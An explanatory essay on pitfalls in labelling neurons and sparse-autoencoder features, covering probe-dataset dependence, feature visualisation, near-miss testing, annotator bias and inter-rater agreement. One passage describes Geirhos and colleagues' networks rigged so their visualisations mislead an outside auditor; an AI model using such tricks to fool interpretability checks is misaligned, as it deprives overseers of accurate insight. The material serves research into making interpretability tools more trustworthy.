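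Quine replied to Goodman that evolution has fitted our sense of similarity to the world, as Buckner (2020) recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. Green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, and noticing grue things would not have. This gives us some reason, though not a conclusive one, to trust the similarities that strike us. David Lewis gave a related answer to puzzles about reference, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* lists as "reference magnetism". On this view, some properties are more natural than others, and words tend to refer to the more natural ones.

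These replies make it reasonable to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" because the speaker has the same kind of eyes and the same evolutionary past as the linguist, which a network does not. Buckner's evidence that this matters comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. In the best-known case, a change too small for people to notice led a classifier to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers only on adversarial images, and these classifiers did well on ordinary photographs. When they instead removed the properties responsible for the errors from the training images, the new classifiers were harder to fool but less accurate. The networks had apparently learned properties that people cannot see but that help to classify real photographs. Researchers had earlier attributed the errors to memorised noise.

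Other experiments suggest that machine perception overlaps more with human perception. Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images, many of which looked like nonsense, and asked which label a computer would give them. People did better than chance on most of the images. Buckner leaves open whether the properties people can't see belong to the objects or are artefacts of the method, as lens flare is in photography.

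The reply from natural categories therefore applies only partly to language models. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and human categories are useful for predicting that text, so at least some of its units probably track them. But training favours whatever lowers the error, which may include a mixture of sentence length, punctuation and position that is easy to compute but has no name in English. It makes sense to test short, familiar labels before stranger ones, but their being short and familiar doesn't show that the stranger ones are false.

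### One neuron, three labels

The best-known case of examples misleading people about a unit comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, treated each position in the list as a neuron. They ran sentences from several sources through the model and read the ones on which a neuron's value was highest. For neuron 221 they found the following:

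| Source of the sentences | What the top examples had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means, as with Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill" |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They report an event and begin with its date, such as 15 September 1940 |
| Sentences from novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase |

Anyone who had seen only the Quora sentences, the top few out of 164,246, could reasonably have labeled neuron 221 "song titles". Other neurons also showed different patterns in different datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 25 neurons at random, and for 20 of them, two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences. Across four datasets (the three above and a second sample of Wikipedia), they counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

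They suggest three causes. One is that each dataset covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier given only BERT's numbers could identify with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, so the datasets occupy different regions of the space those numbers define. As a result, the Quora sentences furthest in a neuron's direction are far from the Wikipedia sentences furthest in that direction.

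That explains why the patterns differ, but not why there are patterns at all. The next cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers. The ten sentences furthest out in a direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic even if the direction is unrelated to it. Two results support this. Annotators agreed on a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions, about the same rate as for real neurons. Where annotators saw a pattern, the distances between the top sentences were also more like those between close neighbours than where they saw none, although the resemblance was weak in both cases. The last cause is that annotators see patterns that are not there, which is a problem with how people rate examples.

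Together, the Quora and Wikipedia lists support a label of the same form as the one Goodman invented: "asks about a song if it comes from Quora, and begins with a date if it comes from Wikipedia". A researcher with only one of the datasets sees half of this label and doesn't notice anything odd.

### Which dataset?

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found the same dependence in an image network that classifies scenes. They labelled 123 of its neurons twice by network dissection, using two collections of photographs with outlined concepts, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty of the 123 neurons received very different labels. Three of the neurons they list show the range, with the overlap score in brackets:

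| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |

The two descriptions of neuron 386 differ only in wording, but in each of the other two pairs, the descriptions cannot both be complete. Explanations of whole predictions also varied with the dataset. A simple statistical method explained the network's answer "hockey arena" by the presence of a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when it used ADE20k, but by a plaything and a road when it used Pascal.

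These neurons might be polysemantic, with each label correct but incomplete. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt this, because a label from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold of 0.04 on the other. That check is weaker than it looks, because the score depends on how common a concept is. They report that dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. The overlap score is the area that the unit's firings and the concept share, divided by the area that either covers. For example, a unit might fire on all dogs and all lamps. If lamps appear in 10 per cent of the images in each collection, are the same size as dogs, and never appear in an image with a dog, then in Pascal "dog" scores 12/(12 + 10), or 0.55, and "lamp" scores 10/22, or 0.45, so the unit's label is "dog". In ADE20k, "lamp" scores 10/10.5, or 0.95, and "dog" only 0.5/10.5, or 0.05. The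 same unit's label switches from "dog" to "lamp" because ADE20k has fewer dogs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes sense for describing what a unit normally does, but it does not always identify a single dataset. BERT was trained on both Wikipedia and a corpus of books, and the patterns for neuron 221 differed between the two. Data that resembles the training set also reveals little about how the unit behaves on unusual inputs, which may be what a safety researcher most wants to know.

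Pooling several datasets into one can also leave some of them out of a neuron's top examples. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset with its ten highest in another, the two ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so a pooled list of ten would have excluded the weaker dataset. Keeping a separate list for each dataset avoids this and fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' main recommendation to test an interpretation on several datasets.

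These studies are several years old, and they concern neurons rather than SAE features. Later work tries to measure how much a label depends on the examples and to account for that dependence. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a procedure that labels a neuron many times, on random resamplings of the probe data, and returns a set of possible concepts instead of one. Under the paper's assumptions, the set has a known probability of containing the true concept. A set reflects the uncertainty better than a single label when the data barely favour one concept over another. But if the probe data are all Quora questions, the procedure can only show that a label depends on which questions were in the sample. It cannot show that the label would change on Wikipedia text unless the researcher includes some.

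### Making examples instead of finding them

Researchers studying image networks can try to avoid choosing a dataset by using activation maximization, which produces synthetic images called feature visualisations. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examines how far these images can mislead.

Geirhos and colleagues began by building networks designed to produce misleading visualisations. In one, they added a small circuit to a unit that responds to photographs of feathers. The circuit detects whether the input is a natural photograph or a synthetic image, which is easy because the two look so different. For photographs it passes on the response to feathers, and for synthetic images it passes on the response of another unit that detects doughnuts. Anyone who visualises the altered unit sees a doughnut, although the unit ignores doughnuts in every real photograph.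 When they altered the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. With a variant of the circuit, they made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. A company could in principle use this method to mislead an outside auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues present it mainly as proof that a unit's visualisation can have nothing to do with its normal behaviour.

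Geirhos and colleagues then looked for the same separation in a network that nobody had tampered with. They used the last layer of an image classifier, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". If the synthetic cat image shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should produce activations in the earlier layers similar to those produced by photographs of cats. They measured this similarity on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0. The similarity rose only in the last third.

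Geirhos and colleagues also prove a general limit on predicting a unit's value from its extreme images. Suppose someone knows the highest and lowest values a unit can take and the images that produce them, and wants to predict the unit's value on a new image. If she always guesses the midpoint of the two values, she will never be wrong by more than half the range. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method and any unit, there is another unit with the same two extreme images and values on which the method is wrong by at least half the range. This is true even if she knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. To do better, she would need much stronger knowledge, for instance that the unit's value is a straight-line function of a single number.

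A worst case of this kind shows that visualisations cannot be guaranteed to be reliable, but not that they mislead people most of the time. The test on the ordinary network covered only the last layer of one model. Geirhos and colleagues regard the images as useful for exploring a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They recommend always looking at real examples as well, but note that a determined adversary can manipulate those too.

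### Strongest firings or the whole range?

The theorem's main idea also applies to natural examples. The top-activating examples show where a unit's activation peaks but show little about the rest of its range, which is why the researcher studying the email neuron didn't notice that it also responded to trains.

The choice of examples matters more now that machines write the labels. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, estimated in a blog post that labelling 1.5 million features of the small model GPT-2 would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on which model wrote the labels. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At that scale, someone sets a single rule for picking the examples for every feature. If that rule leaves out weak firings, all 1.5 million labels are based on examples without them, and no one reads enough of the examples to notice.

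Researchers can instead take a random sample of the inputs on which the unit fired, but it can miss the strongest activations. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 inputs in the dataset, with an activation below 2 on 900 of them and above 8 on only ten. A list of the top ten shows only the strongest one per cent. A researcher who wants to see the whole range might divide the firings into four equal groups by strength, called quartiles, and draw five examples at random from each. The three lower quartiles lie entirely below 2, and so does more than half of the highest, so about 18 of her 20 examples will be weak. She has less than a one in five chance of seeing any of the ten strongest. She could instead divide the activation scale into equal intervals, taking five inputs from 0 to 2, five from 2 to 4, and so on. Her sample would then cover every level, but it would not show that nine in ten firings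 are weak.

Combining top examples with examples from each quartile covers most of this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) gave the model that labeled SAE features up to ten top examples and five from each quartile. The labels can still be wrong, since there may be no short description that fits both strong and weak firings, but the model at least has the evidence of that.

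Researchers can also count words instead of reading examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest band to the highest. In the Quora questions, for example, "quick" became rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. In single datasets, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with the 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed the trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. BERT therefore has some directions with a stable meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues think these would be hard to spot from top examples, because a sentence usually involves several concepts and the top ten sentences may share one that the neuron does not track.

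### Random non-examples or near misses?

A label also has to indicate which inputs the unit does not fire on, so a researcher needs examples of those inputs. The easiest way to get them is to draw inputs at random. The alternative is to look for near misses, which closely resemble the inputs that made the unit fire but did not make it fire themselves.

Suppose a unit fires only on apologies, but a researcher has labelled it "polite messages". She tests the label on 50 office messages that made the unit fire and 50 random ones that did not. The label fits all 50 apologies, since they are polite. Most of the random messages are invoices, agendas and timetables, and perhaps two are polite, so the label is right about 98 of the 100 messages. If she instead picks the 50 non-firing messages from those most similar to the apologies, half of them may be thank-you notes and good wishes. The label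 is then wrong about 25 messages, and its accuracy drops to 75 per cent. Random non-examples make an overly broad label look accurate because the label wrongly covers so few of them.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automated labels for SAE features tend to be too broad, and that sentences similar to the ones that make a feature fire expose this better than random sentences do. Wason's students had the opposite problem, since their rules were too narrow. The difference may come from the examples each has to explain. A student who guesses from three numbers picks the most specific pattern in them. A model that has to cover ten or thirty varied excerpts in one sentence can always choose a wider category, and random non-examples will not show that the category is too wide.

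Delisle and Tan measured how much the choice of examples matters. They trained SAEs on eight language models and randomly sampled 100 active features from each. One language model, Qwen, wrote a one-sentence label for each feature, and another, Mistral, used the label to predict whether the feature would fire on a given excerpt. Each test included up to 50 excerpts on which the feature had fired. One version added 50 random excerpts on which it had not fired, and a harder version instead added up to 50 on which it had not fired but a feature with a similar direction had. The scores below give the probability that Mistral rated an excerpt on which the feature fired higher than one on which it did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

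| Model under study | Random non-examples | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

The score falls in all eight models, from an average of 0.79 to 0.68. When the two language models swap roles, it again falls in all eight, from 0.76 to 0.68. The near misses also change how the models rank. Gemma-2-9B's labels score highest when the non-examples are random, but slightly below those of GPT-2, the oldest model in the table, when they are near misses. With 100 features per model, small differences in rank mean little, but anyone comparing two sets of labels should check that both were tested on the same kind of non-example.

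Delisle and Tan also tested the 100 features in each model whose removal did the most damage, and in one of those sixteen comparisons the labels did better on near misses. A lower score can reflect the judge's mistakes as well as the label's, since telling two similar features apart from a single sentence is hard even when the sentence is accurate. All the excerpts came from Wikipedia articles and none from Quora questions, so a label for a feature that behaved like neuron 221 could pass even the harder test.

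Near misses are also limited. They resemble the examples the researcher already has, so they cannot reveal a second, unrelated cause of firing. Suppose that both apologies and train times cause firing, but all her firing examples are apologies. The messages most similar to them will be thank-you notes, so she will not come across a train time. She can find one by sampling from the whole range of firings, but not by choosing better non-examples.

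A researcher can also start from the label and look for inputs that narrowly fail to fit it, whether or not the unit fires on them. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* with features that appeared to track reasoning. Text written in the style of reasoning but containing no reasoning made such features fire. The original examples could not have revealed this, because the style and the reasoning nearly always occur together in ordinary text.

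### Signs that the examples were too narrow

A reader who has only a label and its examples can begin by listing what else the examples share. The Quora sentences for neuron 221 are about songs, but they are also questions that contain nested quotation marks, name a performer, and ask for a meaning. The set gives no reason to prefer "song titles" over the other descriptions unless it includes a sentence about a song that is not a question, or a question with nested quotation marks that is not about a song.

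It also helps to check whether the same examples appear on other units' lists. In the Quora data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten top sentences for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and another about a Noel Gallagher song was among the top ten for 40. The one per cent of questions that lay furthest from all the others took up 48 per cent of the places on the top-ten lists. When a few unusual inputs strongly activate dozens of units, you can infer little about any one unit from their topic. Removing these inputs does not fully solve the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant one per cent, and then the most distant ten per cent, and still found patterns that changed with the dataset.

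The most direct check of a label is to write new inputs that should make the unit fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports tests that used a feature's activating examples as models for ten newly generated texts. Eight of the features studied did not fire on any of their new texts, even though their labels scored above 0.9 in automated interpretability. Such a label may describe the collected examples very well but miss the shared property that activates the feature. For three of the eight, though, the problem may be the new texts, which placed the expected trigger words at the very start. Before rejecting such a label, a researcher should try the same words later in a passage.

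## Asking people to name and rate features

Even when the examples are well chosen, somebody has to read them and decide what they have in common. Researchers often give this job to annotators, who may be students, crowd workers or colleagues. Annotators write a label for a unit, judge a label that someone else wrote, or do both. Developers also check automatic labels against annotators' answers. But annotators can find a meaning in examples that share none, and some ways of asking make this more likely.

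### How annotators read meaning into a feature

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, propose a new way to train SAEs and describe a small user study that checked their automatic labels. Annotators first read that each neuron activates on a particular word, part of a word or concept. They then see passages that activated the neuron, strongest first, with the activating words highlighted, and describe what the neuron responds to in one sentence of at most 30 words, which should cover all the highlighted words. The sample answers are all confident, such as one describing a neuron that activates on "text about government economic policy". The instructions give annotators no way to say that the passages have nothing in common.

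Anyone who follows such instructions will produce a label for every unit, even those with no describable meaning. Survey researchers have measured a similar effect. In 1980, Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed gave an opinion on repealing the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

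There is some evidence that annotators do the same. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, asked nine people to give names to lists of words typical of certain groups of texts, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. In 17 per cent of the 303 responses, or about 50, the annotator wrote a name despite giving a rating of 1 or 2, and only the rating showed that they had seen little or no concept in the list.

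The first example may also influence how annotators read the rest. If the first passage is an apology for a late payment, an annotator may look for apologies in the next nine, but if another passage had come first, she might have looked for money. Bruner and Potter found a similar effect in 1964 with photographs that came slowly into focus. People who started with a very blurred version recognised the picture less often than people who started with a clearer one, although both groups ended at the same degree of focus. The usual explanation is that early wrong guesses made the picture harder to recognise. Most of Wason's unsuccessful students likewise kept their first idea as part of the rule they announced. The effect remains an inference for units, because neither Jin and colleagues nor Madsen and colleagues report varying the order of the examples.

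When a passage does not fit the label, the annotator can keep the label by making it vaguer. "Apologies" becomes "polite language" and then "language about relationships", which covers almost any email. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed in 1949 that people readily accept vague descriptions as accurate. He gave his students the same personality sketch but told each of them that it was unique to them. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

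Experts also keep labels they know are imprecise. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand. Seventy of the features had an extra note, and 39 of those notes qualified the label with words like "mostly", "sometimes" or "except". A database that stores only the labels omits these qualifications.

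Finally, accepting a suggested label is easier than replacing it. A person asked whether "apologies" fits ten passages only has to find the label tolerable, but to replace it they must think of a better one. In the HIVE experiments, participants believed more than half of the classifier's wrong predictions, although it is hard to know why without a comparison group. A direct test on labels would show the same units to two groups, giving one group a suggested label and asking the other to write its own. Neither of the two annotator studies described above made this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

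The BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole process. Its annotators found patterns in most of the random directions too. Those patterns may have been real, since the top sentences for a random direction often share a topic. The mistake would be to treat a correct description of the sentences as the meaning of the direction.

### Naming, rating and choosing

In *free naming*, annotators see only the examples and write whatever label they like. If several people independently write "apologies", the examples almost certainly contain something people recognise as apologies. However, the answers are hard to compare, because someone has to decide whether "saying sorry" and "regretful tone" count as the same label, and that decision is open to the same biases as the labels.

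Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, designed a version that avoids several of the problems above. They trained a small network to reproduce a bird-photograph classifier's scores for each of 12 species, using only five units per species. For every photograph, they drew heatmaps of the regions that activated the important units, 1,502 in all. Five annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species at once and grouped those that seemed to show the same thing. They could name a group, leave a heatmap unnamed or discard it as noise.

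In this design, annotators don't see any single example first, and they don't have to invent a meaning. They also sorted the heatmaps without assuming that each unit had one meaning, so the researchers could check afterwards whether a unit's heatmaps had ended up in one group or several. The researchers report that a large fraction of the heatmaps showed recognisable concepts and that the annotators agreed to a significant extent. However, this is easier with birds than it would be for most units, because nearly any region of a bird has an ordinary name, such as "wing" or "beak", whether or not the network treats it as a part.

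Rating is much quicker than free naming, so it can cover far more units. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) had five crowd workers rate each of about 1,000 units in an image model on a scale from "not consistent" to "completely consistent". They conclude that the units are highly consistent. But an average of 4 out of 5 means little unless the same workers would give a random set of images a much lower score, such as 1.

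A researcher can supply that comparison by mixing the proposed label with *distractors*, labels that should fit badly. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs did this in the second phase of their study. Guide Labs had built a language model whose predictions pass through a library of 33,732 named concepts. To create the library, a second language model wrote short tags for passages of text, a program grouped similar tags into clusters, and the second model named each cluster. The developers worried that it might have given fluent names to accidental clusters.

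As evidence for each concept, annotators saw a list of words ranked by *lift*, the frequency of a word in texts about the concept divided by its frequency in all texts:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w).

If "verdict" made up one word in 1,000 in texts about trials and one in 50,000 overall, its lift would be 50. For each of 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well several names fitted the list, without knowing where the names came from. Nobody rated a name they had written.

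| Source of the name | Mean fit (1 to 5) | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | 3.98 | 205 |
| Another annotator, from the word list | 3.50 | 402 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 | 205 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 | 205 |
| A deliberately generic phrase | 1.62 | 8 |

The machine's names scored 3.98, clearly better than the distractors. However, names that resembled the right one but belonged to a different concept still scored 2.72, only 1.26 points lower. Some of those names may have partly fitted, since related concepts overlap, but raters clearly did not give wrong labels only the lowest scores.

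The language model's names scored higher than the human names, but the model had read 50 to 100 tags from each cluster, while the people had seen only the word list. The result therefore does not show that the model names clusters better from the same evidence. Its lead was 0.22 points for the lists that annotators had found least coherent and more than 0.5 for the others. Madsen and colleagues reason that the lead would not vary this way if the model were inventing names regardless of the evidence.

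The study supports the claim that these names plausibly describe the word lists, at least on average for 34 concepts. It does not test whether any unit in the network tracks these concepts. The developers trained the network on texts marked with them, but it could have learned something else from those texts.

### Word intrusion and the scores that replaced it

Annotators can also show that they see a pattern without naming or rating anything. A way to test this comes from research on *topic models*, statistical programs that sort the vocabulary of a large collection of documents into topics. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and researchers name it by reading the most probable words, much as they name a unit from its top-activating examples. Before 2009, researchers mostly compared topic models by how well they predicted new documents and assumed that the topics made sense.

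Chang and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested that assumption with a task called *word intrusion*. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. People then picked the word that did not belong. In the list dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, almost everyone picks "apple". If the five topic words have nothing in common, people can only guess and find the intruder about one time in six. The share of people who find it therefore measures how coherent the topic is.

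The models that predicted documents best did not have the most coherent topics, and in several comparisons their topics were less coherent than those of other models. Few people could have learned this by reading the topics and agreeing that they made sense. Word intrusion revealed it because every question has a correct answer that the annotator doesn't know, and a generous interpretation of the list doesn't help to find it.

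The same task works for units. A researcher shows people five messages on which the email neuron fired and one on which it did not, and asks which is the odd one out. A near miss, such as a thank-you note, makes the task harder and more informative than an invoice does. People may fail the task if a unit responds to both apologies and train times, because three apologies, two timetables and an invoice contain no obvious odd one out, so failure does not prove that a unit responds to nothing in particular. If people succeed, this shows that they can see what separates the examples, but not what label they would give it.

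Paying people to find intruders is slow, and researchers soon looked for automatic substitutes. The most popular ones measure how often a topic's words occur near each other in a large body of text. For two words i and j, *normalised pointwise mutual information* is

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j)),

where p(i) is the share of short text windows that contain word i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both. It is 0 if the words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. If each word appears in one per cent of windows and the pair appears in half a per cent, the value is about 0.74. Averaging over all pairs of top words gives the topic's coherence score.

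These automatic scores agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of older topic models. Researchers then used them to rank newer models based on neural networks, usually without asking people again. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle and colleagues (2021) compared the scores with human ratings and word intrusion. They found a winning model when they used the scores, but not when they used the human evaluations.

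Developers of labelled features are now in a similar position. Madsen and colleagues use a language model to judge whether each concept's name matches the words that the concept makes their network more likely to produce, and they cite their human study in support. But people in that study rated names against words taken from texts, so the study alone does not show how closely the language model would agree with people about the words the network promotes. The experience with topic models suggests repeating the human check whenever the kind of model or evidence changes.

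### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

When two annotators judge the same items, researchers usually report how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose two raters each look at 200 messages on which a unit fired and say whether the label fits. Each says "fits" 90 per cent of the time, and their answers are as follows:

| | Second rater: fits | Second rater: does not fit |
|---|---|---|
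| First rater: fits | 165 | 15 |
| First rater: does not fit | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 messages, or 85 per cent, which is only slightly more than they would by chance. Two people who each said "fits" to a random 90 per cent of messages, without reading any, would both say "fits" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent and both say "does not fit" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent.

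*Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The value is low because the raters mostly disagreed about which messages did not fit, and those are the messages that could expose a bad label. In the table, each rater found 20 such messages, but they agreed on only five, compared with the two expected by chance.

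Kappa also depends on the mix of items. If both raters had said "fits" half the time and still agreed on 85 per cent, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.70. Careful raters can get a low kappa because nearly every item has the same correct answer. Researchers should include plenty of items whose correct answer is "no" so that kappa is useful, and readers should ask for the full table of answers alongside it.

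The user study by Jin and colleagues shows why raw percentages can mislead. Three annotators labelled 30 SAE features and then used their own labels to predict which of 15 new passages would make each feature fire. Their predictions matched those of a language model, GPT-5-mini, 97.3 per cent of the time, but many of these decisions are easy. In the sample question for a feature labelled as responding to round shapes, nine of the 15 passages mention nothing round. The annotators and the model agreed less about which features had good labels. The correlation between their scores for whole features averaged 0.74, and for one annotator it was 0.63.

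*From Input to Output* (2026) reports kappa itself. Liu, Li and colleagues built a system in which a language model describes what makes an SAE feature fire, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. One feature responds to "alone" and promotes words like "horrible" and "cruel", and the system's explanation is that cues of isolation evoke strongly negative feelings. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the plausibility of these explanations for 40 features on a five-point scale, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Neither saw the system's scores or the other's ratings.

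The two researchers made the same pass decision for 37 of the 40 features, or 92.5 per cent, with a kappa of 0.826. Chance agreement, calculated from these two figures, was about 57 per cent, far below the 82 per cent in the invented case. This is partly because the sample was chosen to include features with low, middling and high scores. By a common convention, kappa values above 0.8 count as "almost perfect", although Landis and Koch, who proposed the convention in 1977, called its dividing lines arbitrary.

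The same researchers also classified each feature's input and output as the same concept, different but connected concepts, or having no supported connection. They agreed on this classification only 70 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.576, which was less than they agreed on whether an account was plausible.

The high kappa shows that two experts mean much the same thing by "plausible". They were blind to the scores, but both read the system's account and neither had to produce one from the evidence alone. The system had also rewritten its accounts for up to ten rounds, partly to pass a language model's check that the connection made sense, and this process tends to produce convincing stories. Being alone is easy to connect with cruelty, and two people finding the connection natural doesn't show that the network makes it.

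### Errors that all raters share

Kappa is calculated from the raters' answers alone, not from the unit's activations. If a researcher replaced the unit with another that had the same top examples but activated differently on other inputs, the raters would give the same answers and kappa would not change, even if the label were right for the first unit and wrong for the second.

Neuron 221 in BERT shows how raters could agree and still be wrong. Suppose two raters see only the neuron's top sentences from Quora, mixed with some unrelated sentences, and judge whether "song titles" fits each one. Their judgments would probably match almost perfectly. They would also agree that the label describes the neuron, but they would be wrong, because neither has seen the Wikipedia sentences about dates that also activate it.

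Adding more raters would not correct mistakes they all share. If five raters each get 20 per cent of items wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only about 6 per cent. But if they all make the same mistakes because they saw the same misleading examples, the majority is still wrong on 20 per cent, and their perfect agreement makes the result look more reliable than a divided vote would.

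Annotators share many possible sources of error. They read the same examples, usually in the same order, and their instructions tell them to expect a meaning. They also speak the same language and tend to use the same familiar categories. A language model used as an extra rater is less independent than it seems, because it learned those categories from human writing and often receives the same examples and instructions.

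Low agreement is more informative, since it shows that something is wrong with the label, the instructions or the raters. In the naming phase of their study, Madsen and colleagues measured how consistently people rated the coherence of the word lists. The intraclass correlation was 0.43, where 1 means that all the differences between ratings come from the lists and 0 means that none do. The raters all agreed on whether a list was coherent for only 53 per cent of the concepts. Some of the lists came from technical fields, so a lone dissenter could have been right, as when a physicist might have recognised a concept where others saw noise.

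### One label for 101 features

A label that is true and that everyone accepts may still give very little information about the feature. The 722 features that McCann reanalysed come from two small language models and have only 235 distinct labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", is shared by 101 features in 18 places in the two networks. About 82 per cent of the features share their label with at least one other.

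The annotators' notes suggest that the 101 features are not all alike. One fires in algebra, another in scientific writing, and a third mainly when the noun follows a preposition, as in "under the tables". The annotator wrote "not sure if spurious" about the third. A reader told that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" does not know which of these is involved.

McCann measures the loss in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to pick out the right one. The average over all features is

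H = Σ (n/N) log₂ n,

where the sum runs over the different labels and N is 722. A label used only once adds nothing. "Plural nouns" adds (101/722) × 6.66, or about 0.93 bits, which is roughly a third of the total of 2.85. On average, a person who has read the label is about as uncertain as if she had to choose among seven equally likely features.

The percentages may be slightly off, because the counts for the two models, 470 and 277, do not add up to 722 even after removing the one duplicate that McCann mentions. The features are also not a random sample. The most common labels mostly concern singular and plural or "he" and "she", and McCann acknowledges that many of the larger model's features come from the same conceptual area. Features chosen from across a network would probably share fewer labels. McCann expects machine-written labels to be shared at least as often as these but did not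 test this.

Features that share a label may all be labeled correctly. A network may well keep information about plural nouns in many places because it uses that information at several stages of processing. But a shared label does not identify a particular feature. Rating tasks do not detect this problem, because a rater who sees each of the 101 features separately can truthfully say "fits" every time.

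Raters have to compare features to catch a label that fits more than one of them. McCann proposes taking two features that often fire on the same texts and finding passages on which only one of them fires. A judge who knows the first feature's label then rates how likely that feature is to fire on each passage. If both features respond to plural nouns, a judge given the label "plural nouns" will rate the right passage higher only about half the time, while one given "plural nouns in algebra" might do much better. McCann intended the test for language models, but people could also be the judges. The test is still only a proposal, as is McCann's alternative that takes less work, which is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share it. The division seems too harsh, since it would divide a perfectly accurate label's score by 101 just because the network has 101 features for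 the same thing.

### Designing the task

*Blinding* means keeping from raters the facts that could sway them. For a unit's label, the most important fact to hide is which inputs made the unit fire. A rater checking the label "apology" may decide that "Unfortunately the room is taken" is an apology because she knows the unit fired on it. If she first marks a mix of messages as apologies or not, and the researcher compares her marks with the activations afterwards, she cannot adjust her definition to fit them. She also should not know who wrote the label or how well it scored elsewhere. Blinding cannot fix a bad choice of examples. If every sentence comes from Quora, hiding the source from raters does not make the sample more varied.

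Raters have to see the label they are judging, but they need not know whether it is the real one. Liu and colleagues could have paired some features with accounts written for other features, as Madsen and colleagues did with names. A high plausibility rating would then be more informative, because readers could see how often raters also found the wrong account plausible.

A "no pattern" option lets annotators say they found nothing. The experiment with the non-existent law suggests that this makes a large difference, and that it works best when the researcher asks "Do these passages have something in common?" before asking for a label. Some annotators will choose the option to save effort, so the researcher should require a sentence of explanation for either answer. She should also publish how many units nobody could name, because dropping them without saying so would make the network look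 more understandable than it is.

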